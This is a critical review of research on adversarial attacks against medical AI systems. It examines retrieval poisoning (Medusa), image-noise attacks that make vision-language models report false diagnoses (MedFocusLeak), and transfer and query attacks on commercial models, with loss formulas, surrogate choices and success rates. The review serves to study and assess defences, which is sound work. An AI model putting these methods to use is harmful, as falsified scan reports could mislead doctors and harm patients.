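$$P=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|g_j-\bar g\|^2=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|g_j\|^2-\|\bar g\|^2 .$$

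Shang and colleagues take this idea from invariant risk minimisation, a training method for finding patterns that hold across different environments. They treat each surrogate as an environment, and noise that affects all the surrogates in the same way should also work on an unseen model.

The formula does not quite measure that. Each g_j belongs to a different embedding space, and the first coordinate of one model's embedding need not mean anything like the first coordinate of another's. If the gradients are unrelated and so roughly perpendicular, the penalty reduces to

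$$P\approx\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|g_j\|^2 .$$

Minimising it then shrinks the gradients instead of aligning them. For this loss, a gradient shrinks as the false reports overtake the true one, so the penalty would mainly push the attack to succeed on the surrogates where it is still failing. That could also help transfer, but not for the reason the researchers give. Gradients with respect to the pixels would be comparable across models, and the released code may use those.

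The optimisation splits the surrogates into a training group and a held-out group, and updates the noise in two loops:

1. In the inner loop, add 0.1 times the penalty to the average loss on the training group. Then take a PGD step of 1/255 that follows the running total of all gradients so far instead of the latest one.
2. In the outer loop, make the same kind of update using the loss on the held-out group, without the penalty.

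The settings are five inner iterations and 100 outer ones. The printed algorithm runs the loops one after the other, which would mean five updates on the training group followed by 100 on the held-out group. If the inner loop instead runs inside each outer iteration, as the names suggest, the training group gets 500 updates and the held-out group 100. Either way, the held-out models help shape the noise, so they are additional surrogates and not an independent check on transfer.

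### Which models were surrogates and which were targets

Shang and colleagues attacked three retrievers, PMC-CLIP, MONET and BiomedCLIP. They list three medical surrogates, MGVLA, MedCLIP and LoVT, along with OpenAI's general-purpose CLIP ViT-B/16. They also describe a "leave-one-out" procedure in which one model is the target retriever and "the other two" are surrogates. An appendix similarly describes attacking PMC-CLIP with "the remaining models" and CLIP.

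This wording allows two readings. The list of surrogates may be complete, in which case the leave-one-out step only divides the three medical surrogates between the loops. Or the attack on PMC-CLIP may have used MONET and BiomedCLIP as surrogates. The first reading fits most of the paper, including its table of models. The second would make the test easier, because PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP were both trained on figures from PubMed Central, a public archive of medical articles.

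The Medusa paper also lists a vision transformer as PMC-CLIP's image encoder, but Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *PMC-CLIP*, built the model with a convolutional one. *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (Allen School, University of Washington, 2024) describes MONET as a model that links images of skin diseases to medical terms. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, MONET has a CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder and was trained on 105,550 image-text pairs. The last column of the table draws on these sources and on Zhang and colleagues' descriptions of BiomedCLIP and MedCLIP.

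| Model | Role | Encoders listed in the Medusa paper | Encoders according to other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | target | ViT-B/16, BERT-base | ResNet-50, PubMedBERT |
| MONET | target | ResNet-50, LSTM | CLIP ViT-L/14, a text transformer |
| BiomedCLIP | target | ViT-L/14, BERT-large | ViT-B or smaller, PubMedBERT |
| MedCLIP | surrogate | ViT-B/16, PubMedBERT | Swin Transformer, BioClinicalBERT |

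Shang and colleagues fine-tuned the retrievers, which explains how a skin model could search chest X-ray reports. But fine-tuning does not change a model's architecture from a transformer to a ResNet, so either their table contains errors or the experiment used other models under these names.

The discrepancy matters because Shang and colleagues use the table to argue that surrogates and targets have nothing important in common. They state that no surrogate was trained on the same dataset as a retriever. But Zhang and colleagues report that MedCLIP's training data included MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned MONET on that collection and took the test images and many of the stored reports from it. The attacker still had no access to the retrievers' weights, so this remains a black-box test, but the models are less independent than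 the paper claims.

### Success by retriever and perturbation budget

The researchers tested the attack on the detection of pneumonia and oedema (fluid in the lungs). For each disease, the store held 1,000 reports or texts about it and 1,000 normal reports. They attacked 100 chest X-rays that the system had already called normal, and tried to make it report disease. They did not test whether the attack could hide a disease. The generators were LLaVA-Med and LLaVA, the general-purpose model it is based on.

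DeepSeek, a language model, judged the generated reports and counted an attack as successful if the report contained any definite sign of the target disease. As a check, three medical annotators labelled 500 reports by majority vote, and DeepSeek agreed with them on 96.6 per cent. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly found disease in about six of 250 normal reports.

The table shows Medusa's success rate, in per cent, on pneumonia with LLaVA-Med. Each figure in brackets is the higher of the success rates for two baselines, ENS and SVRE, which also combine several surrogates.

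| ε | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP | Medusa's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98 (96) | 14 (4) | 48 (31) | 53 |
| 4/255 | 95 (99) | 35 (5) | 53 (27) | 61 |
| 8/255 | 98 (96) | 63 (2) | 66 (31) | 76 |
| 16/255 | 98 (99) | 57 (2) | 76 (30) | 77 |
| 32/255 | 99 (98) | 87 (10) | 93 (39) | 93 |

The abstract claims an average success rate of over 90 per cent "under appropriate parameter configuration", but only the bottom row supports this. At the same budget, the average was 82 per cent on pneumonia with LLaVA and 83 per cent on oedema with either generator. Without PMC-CLIP, only one of 40 combinations of retriever, generator, task and budget exceeded 90 per cent. A budget of 32/255 lets every pixel value change by up to about an eighth of the full range, and the researchers did not test whether radiologists would notice.

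With 100 images per setting, a rate near 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points. Chance could therefore explain the drop on MONET between 8/255 and 16/255, but not the much larger overall rise on MONET and BiomedCLIP.

Most of Medusa's advantage over the baselines remains without its penalty and its general-purpose surrogate, CLIP. When Shang and colleagues removed both at 8/255, success on MONET with LLaVA-Med fell from 63 to 51 per cent, still far above the baselines' 2 per cent. Removing only the penalty lowered success by 5 to 11 points across the retrievers and generators, and removing only CLIP lowered it by 1 to 7. According to the appendix, the baselines push an image away from its correct report but do not pull it towards a pneumonia report, so their objective does not specifically favour the error that the judge counted. Testing the baselines with Medusa's loss would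 show how much its two loops add.

### How false documents reach the written report

The generator receives the altered X-ray as well as the false documents, but Medusa's noise targets only the retriever. The two generators gave similar results, 63 and 62 per cent on MONET at 8/255, which suggests that the retrieved documents cause most of the errors. A sample report from the oedema task also suggests this, because it describes a pacemaker and an old shoulder fracture as "unchanged" although the system had classed the X-ray as normal. The generator probably copied these details from other patients' reports.

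The same sample states that there is no pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), then that effusions on both sides have shrunk. A sample from the pneumonia task describes pneumonia in both lungs and also calls the lungs clear. DeepSeek counted both as successes because each mentions the target disease. A doctor would have good reason to question such reports, so the success rate probably overstates how often the attack would mislead a careful reader.

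*HV-Attack* (2025) uses two perturbations against general-purpose systems. The first misleads the search, as Medusa's does, and the second disrupts how the generator interprets the image. Together they are meant to make the image and the retrieved documents conflict. A medical version might do more damage than Medusa, but it might also produce even more reports that contradict themselves.

### The unexplained results on PMC-CLIP

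In the pneumonia tests on PMC-CLIP with LLaVA-Med, the baselines succeeded on 93 to 99 per cent of images at every perturbation budget (ε). Medusa's success rate ranged from four percentage points below the better baseline to two points above it. Increasing ε sixteenfold barely changed the results of any of the three attacks. At ε = 8/255, the stripped-down version of Medusa succeeded on 84 per cent of images, compared with 96 per cent for ENS, which had no pneumonia target.

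Shang and colleagues conclude that PMC-CLIP is highly sensitive to small perturbations. They may be right, but PMC-CLIP was also the least useful of the three retrievers on clean images. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on pneumonia was 78.4 per cent with PMC-CLIP, compared with 81.9 with BiomedCLIP and 85.4 with MONET. If PMC-CLIP barely separates normal chest reports from pneumonia reports, a tiny shift in the image's embedding could change most of the five documents retrieved.

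Such a shift looks like a targeted attack because half of the documents in the store concern pneumonia. Five documents chosen at random would include at least one about pneumonia 97 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent if only 5 per cent of the documents concerned pneumonia. Noise that only scrambled the search could therefore push many reports towards pneumonia, and the success rate does not show whether the noise scrambled the search or steered it towards pneumonia documents.

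Separating these explanations requires two controls, and neither appears in the paper or its appendix. One is the success rate on the same 100 X-rays without noise, resized and saved in the same way as the attacked images. This rate should be near zero because the system had already called the images normal, but the researchers do not say which of the six combinations of retriever and generator did so. The appendix gives only overall accuracy and F1 scores for clean images. For PMC-CLIP with LLaVA-Med on pneumonia, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.807. If half of the test images were normal and F1 treats pneumonia as the positive class, the system reported pneumonia in about a third of normal X-rays. If the images were checked with a different combination from the one attacked, such errors could have inflated the success rate considerably, though not to 96 per cent.

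The missing random-noise control matters more. If random noise of ±2/255 also produced pneumonia reports for nine images in ten, PMC-CLIP's results would show that the search engine is unstable and would not be evidence of adversarial transfer. If random noise rarely produced them, PMC-CLIP would be highly vulnerable to optimised noise, even from simple untargeted attacks.

MONET gives the strongest evidence of transfer. The baselines' noise had the same limits as Medusa's but rarely produced a pneumonia report, so it serves as a partial control. Medusa's success rate on MONET rose from 14 per cent at 2/255 to 87 per cent at 32/255, as one would expect if the noise were steering the search. The evidence from BiomedCLIP is weaker than that from MONET but stronger than that from PMC-CLIP. The baselines' success rate on BiomedCLIP stayed between 25 and 39 per cent at all budgets, and some of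 that may be unrelated to the perturbation. At 8/255, Medusa exceeded the better baseline by 61 percentage points on MONET, 35 on BiomedCLIP and 2 on PMC-CLIP.

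## Attacks on medical models that write diagnoses and answers

Medusa works by feeding false documents to a language model. Many medical models write about a scan without looking anything up, so an attacker who wants a false report must change what the model takes from the image itself. Prompt injection is a different attack because it relies on instructions that the model reads. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann and colleagues (2025) tested it on four models. Jailbreaks also differ because they aim to get past safety rules.

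### From image noise to a false sentence

A model that writes text computes its answer y from an image x and a written question q as

$$y=G\big(P(f(x)),\,q\big),$$

where f is the vision encoder, P the projector and G the language model. The language model never receives the pixels. If noise moves the embedding close to that of a scan with pneumonia, G gets nearly the same input as it would for that scan.

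An attacker who does not have f can compute the noise on another encoder g, usually an open CLIP model. Suppose f and g arrange images in the same way, apart from a rotation and a change of scale s. Then for any two images a and b,

$$\|f(a)-f(b)\|=s\,\|g(a)-g(b)\|,$$

so noise that brings a scan close to a chosen picture in g also brings it close in f. Real encoders match only approximately. Researchers also measure the match on unaltered images, and it may break down on images with noise.

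Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used centred kernel alignment to compare CLIP encoders with those of two open text-writing models on 1,000 photographs. Some pairs of encoders were more similar just before the last layer than at the last layer, so their attack targets several late layers. It succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 29.1 per cent for M-Attack, an earlier method, when both used the same three CLIP surrogates. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the choice of layers may explain only part of the gain.

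An attack computed on one model can fail on another even when their encoders are similar. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that the noise must change the target's embedding, and that the changed embedding must then change the words the target writes. They computed noise on CLIP ViT-L/14 and asked other models to name the object in small photographs, choosing from ten possible answers.

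| Target | Vision encoder | Errors, clean | Errors, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14, like the surrogate | 7.2% | 65.2% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 17.2% | 67.4% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 13.4% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own design | 9.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | not public | 2.2% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not public | 8.0% | 31.8% |

LLaVA still named about a third of the objects correctly even though the attacker had the same kind of encoder, so a disturbed embedding does not always lead to a wrong answer. Much of the effect carried over to the models with other encoders, where error rates rose by 24 to 50 percentage points.

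The noise should also work for any question the user asks. An attack on the encoder alone does not depend on the question, but it may fail to change the answer to a particular one. *SPARTA* addresses this for medical models by altering the image's frequencies while optimizing a learnable text to counteract the attack, so that the perturbation works across questions.

### How MedFocusLeak builds a false diagnosis

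Ghosh and colleagues designed their attack, MedFocusLeak, to produce a wrong diagnosis that a doctor might believe. It works as follows:

1. Give GPT-4 the findings for a scan and ask for a fixed number of small edits that change their medical meaning, such as "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate".
2. Print the false findings on a blank white picture, then optimise the picture's pixels and its words in turn. The result is the target picture.
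3. Use MedSAM to outline the diagnostically important region, and choose the ten largest square patches outside it.
4. Add noise to those patches only. At each PGD step, take random crops of the scan and the target picture, and make their embeddings more similar in four CLIP models.
5. In the same steps, shift the surrogate's attention from the lesion to the background.

Steps 4 and 5 together solve

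$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ -\cos\big(E(\tau(x+M\odot\delta)),\,E(\tau(t))\big)+\lambda\,\log\frac{A_{\text{lesion}}}{A_{\text{background}}},$$

averaged over random crops τ. Here t is the target picture, M is a mask that is 1 inside the ten patches and 0 elsewhere, E stands for the CLIP encoders, and each A is the total attention on a region. If the lesion gets 60 per cent of the attention and the background 40, the logarithm is 0.41. If the attack turns that into 30 and 70 per cent, it falls to −0.85. The constant λ sets how much this counts against the similarity of the embeddings.

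Imitating a picture of printed words may work because CLIP learned from captioned images that often contain writing, so its embedding of the picture probably reflects some of what the words mean. The added noise does not form readable words on the scan.

Two details in the paper are unclear. The attention term uses image-text weights from a "fusion block", but CLIP encodes images and texts separately and has no such block. The paper names only the four CLIP models as surrogates, so either another model supplied these weights or the code uses a substitute. The printed update for the target picture's pixels also raises a similarity that the text says should be disrupted, so one of the signs is probably wrong.

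The paper is also inconsistent about what the target receives. Its threat model allows the attacker to change the image, the prompt or both, and its conclusion mentions perturbing both. But the evaluation protocol in the appendix uses the same prompt and settings for the clean and attacked runs. Under that protocol, the target receives only the altered scan and an ordinary question, and the false findings are used only to compute the noise, so the results below are for an image attack.

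### What its scores measure

The main score, MTR, comes from the GPT-4 judge, which compares the answers before and after the attack. The judge gives 0.9 to 1.0 when a critical diagnostic detail has changed plausibly, 0.4 to 0.6 when the change is minor or ambiguous, and 0.2 to 0.3 when nothing medically important has changed. A score of 0.1 or less means the answer describes another type of scan or brings in unrelated findings. An average of 0.48 therefore does not mean 48 per cent of attacks succeeded. The appendix also calls MTR a success rate but gives no threshold for success.

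The second score, AvgSim, is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and attacked scans in Med-CLIP, a medical image-text encoder. Ghosh and colleagues use it to measure how well the noise is hidden. However, the attack works by changing the embeddings that similar encoders produce, so AvgSim partly measures the attack's effect on models. People may judge the same images differently.

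A third score, MAS, combines the other two. The appendix defines it as their geometric mean, which for GPT-5 would be √(0.48 × 0.85), or 0.64. The main table gives 0.40, close to the product of the two scores. A later table on the choice of surrogates mostly uses the geometric mean, and this difference in formula makes its MAS values look much higher than those in the main table. The judge's score is not affected by this inconsistency.

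### Results on six models

The researchers attacked 1,000 public images with ε = 16/255. The images were chest X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound images and close-up photographs of skin. The table gives the judge's average score for MedFocusLeak and for the best of five earlier attacks on each model.

| Target | Type | Best earlier attack | MedFocusLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | general, open | 0.69 | 0.79 |
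| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | general, open | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | medical, open | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | general, commercial | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general, commercial | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| MedVLM-R1 | medical, open | 0.35 | 0.40 |

MedFocusLeak scored highest on every model, but only by 0.05 to 0.10. The paper's text makes its lead on GPT-5 look larger than the table does. The text reports a combined score of 0.408 for MedFocusLeak, "nearly doubling the strongest baseline (0.225)", but the table lists 0.330 for AttackVLM, an earlier attack.

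These scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because we don't know what an attack with no effect would score. Under the judge's instructions it should score 0.2 to 0.3, and the score on GPT-5 would then be only modestly higher. Yet some weakened versions of MedFocusLeak scored 0.03 and 0.04. Either the judge scored unchanged answers lower than instructed, or those versions made the models describe the wrong kind of scan. Scoring pairs of answers to the same clean scan would have settled this, but the paper reports no such control.

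The results for BioMedLlama-Vision show why the control matters. The five earlier attacks scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on MRI scans but between 0.03 and 0.22 on mammograms, while MedFocusLeak scored 0.93 and 0.29. The model's answers on MRI scans may simply be unstable, since five different attacks all scored so highly there. Scores against GPT-5 varied much less, from 0.45 to 0.51 across the six kinds of image.

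Some changes were serious. In one example, the report on a brain MRI changed from a possible tumour to a normal scan. In another, a possible melanocytic (pigmented) skin lesion was reported as malignant melanoma. Ghosh and colleagues also ran the classification test on 100 chest X-rays, and BioMedLlama-Vision gave the wrong class more than 90 per cent of the time. They do not report how often it was wrong on the same X-rays before the attack.

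### Which parts of the attack matter

The next table gives the judge's scores for reduced versions of MedFocusLeak on three of the models. The "pixels only" and "words only" versions each optimise just one part of the target picture.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.74 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.39 |
| Target picture, pixels only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
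| Target picture, words only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| No attention loss | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| ε = 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| ε = 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Without CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Without CLIP ViT-G/14 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The words in the target picture account for most of the attack's effect. On MedVLM-R1, optimising the pixels as well added almost nothing. Without the attention loss, MedFocusLeak scored below the best earlier attack on all three models, so its advantage depends on that loss, which is the part of the method the paper explains least clearly.

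Removing the largest CLIP model, ViT-G/14, from the ensemble weakened the attack more than cutting ε to a quarter. This is surprising because an ensemble is meant to avoid dependence on any one surrogate. ViT-G/14 may resemble the targets' encoders more than the other surrogates do, which would fit Nie and colleagues' finding that it is highly similar to InternVL-3.5. An attacker who chose surrogates poorly would get much weaker results than those in the main table.

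The three medical interns rated the attacked cases on scales from 1 to 5.

| Attack | Harm done by the text | Image quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| MedFocusLeak | 3.94 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

For the text, 3 means mildly misleading and 5 means likely to cause a serious diagnostic error, so the interns considered many of the changes clinically important. For image quality, 5 means indistinguishable from the original and 3 means the noise is noticeable but the scan is still readable. A rating of 3.5 is closer to noticeable than to indistinguishable, which contradicts the paper's claim that the perturbations are imperceptible. MedFocusLeak did better than the other attacks partly because it leaves the lesion and much of the background untouched.

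### Noise in the background or on the lesion

Putting noise in the background of a medical image may help hide it from doctors if they look mainly at the lesion, but it may also weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that noise in the background of photographs transferred poorly because the target model often does not use those regions when it generates text. Their attack concentrates the noise on the objects mentioned in a caption.

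The two results can both be right. Zhang and colleagues try to destroy the evidence on the object that supports the correct answer. MedFocusLeak adds evidence for a false answer and is designed to make the model attend to it. This explanation fits the drop in MedFocusLeak's scores without the attention loss, since little then draws the model's attention to the background noise. Ghosh and colleagues did not report a version of their attack with the noise on the lesion, so it is unknown how much hiding the noise in the background weakens the attack. They note that pathology slides have little background in which to hide it.

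MedFocusLeak attributes transfer to attention being "a shared semantic property across architectures". Zhang and colleagues' measurements give this limited support. They selected the fifth of an image that each model weighted most heavily and measured the overlap between models as intersection over union. Two random fifths would score about 0.11, because they would share about 4 per cent of the image and together cover 36 per cent. LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 0.112, about chance, although LLaVA contains that type of encoder. The score was about twice as high, at 0.223, when a caption helped to select the regions in CLIP. MedFocusLeak also uses text to define attention, so it may benefit from this partial agreement.

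In their one medical test, Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 chest X-rays divided evenly among normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. GPT-4.1 chose the wrong class for 61 per cent of them. Random guessing would be wrong 75 per cent of the time, and the three abnormal classes can look very similar. Zhang and colleagues do not report GPT-4.1's error rate on the clean X-rays, so readers cannot tell how many of the errors the noise caused.

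### Eighteen cancer cases

Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, compared direct and transferred attacks on the same medical model, MedGemma. They used 18 images of laboratory-confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. Direct attacks, which had full access to MedGemma, succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Transferred attacks, which used noise computed on OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and BLIP, succeeded 37 per cent of the time.

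BiomedCLIP is a medical encoder, so the experiment did not test transfer from general models alone. The table gives all four transfer results, with 95 per cent Wilson confidence intervals for 18 independent cases.

| Target | Success rate | Successes out of 18 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 8 | 25–66% |
| MedGemma | 37% | not a whole number | 19–60% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 17% | 3 | 6–39% |
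| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | 1 | 1–26% |

No number of successes out of 18 gives 37 per cent. All four rates would fit 54 trials, such as three per image, but the abstract does not give the number. Repeating an attack on one image reveals little about other patients, so the intervals for 18 cases are still a reasonable guide.

GPT-5 and MedGemma are too close to rank. The difference between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet is probably real, because a gap as large as 8 to 1 would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time if both were equally vulnerable. But the abstract gives neither ε nor the criterion of success, and a model that already missed some cancers on clean images could appear more vulnerable than it was. These rates also can't be compared with MedFocusLeak's scores, even though both studies include GPT-5.

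### Attacks that query the target or use its encoder

An attacker who can question the target many times may not need a surrogate. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, assumes access to the model's next-token scores, which show how likely the model considers each possible next word or answer letter. A zero-order method estimates the gradient from such scores alone. A typical version tries a small change h in a random direction u and in the opposite direction, then computes

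$$\frac{L(x+hu)-L(x-hu)}{2h}\,u .$$

The study restricts the search to smooth, low-frequency patterns, so the attack has far fewer numbers to adjust than there are pixels. On multiple-choice questions, the attack changed more than 40 per cent of initially correct answers from two sizes of MedGemma and a general model, Qwen3-VL. It worked better on colour images than when it could change only brightness, which suggests that X-rays and CT scans may be somewhat harder to attack this way.

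This success rate is similar to those for transfer to MedGemma and GPT-5, but this query attack would fail against a service that returns only text, whereas a transfer attack needs no answers from the target. The query attack does have the advantage of working directly on the target, so it does not depend on how closely the target resembles a CLIP model.

The result is harder to interpret because the study used MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions with long patient descriptions. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, found that models did about as well on these questions without the images. When they attacked the larger MedGemma on the same test, its accuracy fell only from 26.9 to 25.5 per cent.

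A small drop in accuracy can hide many changed answers. Suppose a model gets 269 of 1,000 questions right. If an attack makes 108 of those answers wrong, which is 40 per cent, but corrects 93 of the 731 wrong ones, accuracy falls only from 26.9 to 25.4 per cent. When a model is mostly guessing, its correct answers may change easily under any disturbance, so the 40 per cent figure needs to be compared with the share of correct answers that random noise of the same size makes wrong.

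Banerjee and Saifuddin computed adversarial noise on the vision encoder with ε = 4/255 and ten PGD steps. They name no separate surrogate and did not test transfer, so their results measure how fragile each model is when the attacker has its encoder. On ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 85.9 to 74.1 per cent. It lost 14.1 points on questions about location and 10.9 on whether something was present, so an attack may leave a finding in the report but put it in the wrong lung. Their random-noise control covered general photographs and did not include MedGemma.

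### Medical tuning and step-by-step reasoning

Medical training does not consistently protect models from transferred noise. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the medical model MedVLM-R1 was the hardest to mislead, but the other medical model, BioMedLlama-Vision, was easier to mislead than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Shiroshima and Takemoto's study, the attack success rate against MedGemma was between the rates against GPT-5 and the two Claude models. Neither study compared a medical model with the general model it was built from, so differences in size, encoder or clean accuracy could explain these rankings.

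Banerjee and Saifuddin's results look more favourable to medical training. The general model Gemma-4 fell from 76.4 to 17.4 per cent on the chest X-ray questions, a far larger drop than MedGemma's. When the attacks limited the total size of the noise instead of the change to each pixel, Gemma-4 fell by 21.7 points and MedGemma by 13.6. But Gemma-4 is newer than MedGemma and is not the model MedGemma was built on. The attacks also targeted each model's own encoder, so the comparison does not show which model would better resist noise made using CLIP.

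Tests with ordinary image damage can also make medical models look safer than they are. In Cui and colleagues' benchmark, medical models lost less than 20 per cent of their question-answering accuracy on damaged images, far less than Gemini-2.5-flash did. But *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that models with standard medical fine-tuning fell to about 25 to 26 per cent accuracy under PGD attacks. Medical fine-tuning can thus leave a model highly fragile unless developers also train it against attacks.

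Ghosh and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes models more robust, because MedVLM-R1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had low attack scores. But GPT-5, which they do not include in their reasoning group, scored 0.48, the same as Gemini. The models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Nie and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and found that more reasoning gave no reliable protection and could make the attack more effective. *SafeMed-R1* reports the opposite for medical models under PGD attacks, where versions that reason before answering did better than versions that answer directly. The studies used different models, images and attacks, so both results could hold. Reasoning might help a model detect that a supposed finding conflicts with the patient's history. But it can't recover details that the encoder has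 lost, and a longer explanation built on a false finding may only make the error more convincing.

### Tests on newer commercial models

Newer models have replaced the versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude in these medical studies. Attacks still transfer to the newer models, though the tests used ordinary images rather than medical ones. Nie and colleagues report an average success rate of 77.1 per cent on ten commercial models, including 81.6 per cent on Claude 4.6 and 80.9 per cent on Gemini 3.1. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of images and reports an average of 66.7 per cent on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are no longer their developers' latest models.

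These averages depend heavily on the criterion of success. The attacker alters a picture to make the model describe it as a different, chosen picture, and a judge scores how closely the description matches the chosen one. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports results at a strict threshold of 0.8. That study and Nie and colleagues both tested M-Attack with the same three types of CLIP surrogate.

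| Target | M-Attack, Nie and colleagues | M-Attack, threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 5.7% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 9.3% |

The studies may also differ in their images and settings, but the choice of threshold probably explains much of the gap. The stricter study's own attack reached 17.7 per cent on GPT-5.4, 25.0 per cent on Claude 4.6 and 30.7 per cent on the newer Claude 4.7, so newer versions are not necessarily harder to attack.

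No published study appears to have tried such an attack on these newer models with medical images. Results on ordinary images show that noise made using CLIP can still affect them, but making a model describe an unrelated photograph as a market scene is different from changing one finding on a chest X-ray. A general CLIP model can represent two chest X-rays with different diagnoses almost identically, which leaves the attacker less difference to exploit. A doctor would also immediately reject a report describing a market, but might not notice one that puts a real opacity in the wrong lung.

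## Whether shared pretraining widens the attack surface

Most attacks on medical models start from weights that anyone can download. The view that shared pretraining is therefore to blame for all the damage they do combines three claims, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: one public encoder gives an attacker a way into many tasks | Compute noise on the encoder alone and try it on many tools that use the encoder | Most tools fail, whatever their task |
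| Transfer: common pretraining makes noise carry between models | Compare pairs of models that share pretraining with pairs that don't | Noise carries over better between models that share it |
| Fragility: a pretrained model breaks more easily than one trained for the task alone | Attack each model using its own weights | The pretrained model fails at a smaller ε |

The evidence is strongest that a public encoder exposes the models built on it. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) defines the attacker's goal strictly, as noise that defeats any model built on the encoder, whatever its task, even after fine-tuning. Existing attacks fall short of that, but Pulfer and colleagues found that an attack on DINOv2's embeddings did at least 80 per cent as much damage to classification and segmentation as attacks designed for each task. *From Pretrain to Pain*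 (2025), which studies video models, points out that attackers often fine-tune a surrogate to mimic the target, which is difficult without the target's data. A public encoder lets them skip that step.

The risk from sharing an encoder depends on how well attacks transfer to other encoders. Suppose hospitals run 100 tools, and an attack computed on one encoder breaks 60 per cent of the tools that use it. If all 100 tools use that encoder, 60 fail. If the tools are spread evenly over ten encoders and the attack breaks 10 per cent of those on the other nine, only 15 fail. But if it breaks half of those, 51 fail, so using ten encoders hardly helps. The noise pattern that Wang and colleagues computed on UNI2-h suggests that pathology may be closer to the last case.

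### Early evidence from ImageNet

Researchers tested the transfer claim before medical foundation models were common, when many developers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) trained two convolutional networks, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, from either ImageNet weights or random ones. The tasks were to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 kinds of finding in chest X-rays, and metastases in lymph-node tiles. The researchers averaged the results of FGSM and PGD attacks with ε equivalent to about 2.5/255. The table gives AUROC when the surrogate and target had the same architecture and training data.

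| Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Eye disease | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random | no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

An AUROC of 0 is worse than guessing. It means that the attack reversed the ranking, so that diseased eyes scored below healthy ones.

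In all three tasks, pretrained and randomly initialized targets both lost more performance when the surrogate had the same type of initialization. This supports the idea that attacks transfer because models are similar. The pretrained eye network failed completely against attacks from a pretrained surrogate but kept an AUROC of 0.80 against attacks from one trained from random weights, so it was not simply fragile to any adversarial noise.

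On lymph-node tiles, however, noise transferred better between two networks trained from random weights than between two pretrained ones. Pretraining also did not improve clean performance on that task, whereas it added 0.08 on eye disease and 0.03 on chest X-rays. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks that benefit more from pretraining keep more of their ImageNet features, which brings their decision boundaries closer together. Three tasks are too few to establish this pattern. On eye disease and chest X-rays, pretraining also increased transfer between different architectures, so identical starting weights can't be the only cause of the increase.

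Attacks also transferred better when the surrogate and target shared task data. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments on lymph-node tiles, a target trained from random weights had an AUROC under attack of 0.41 when the surrogate shared its training data, and 0.67 when the surrogate was trained on other patients' tiles. Most hospitals' private data would give them some of this protection.

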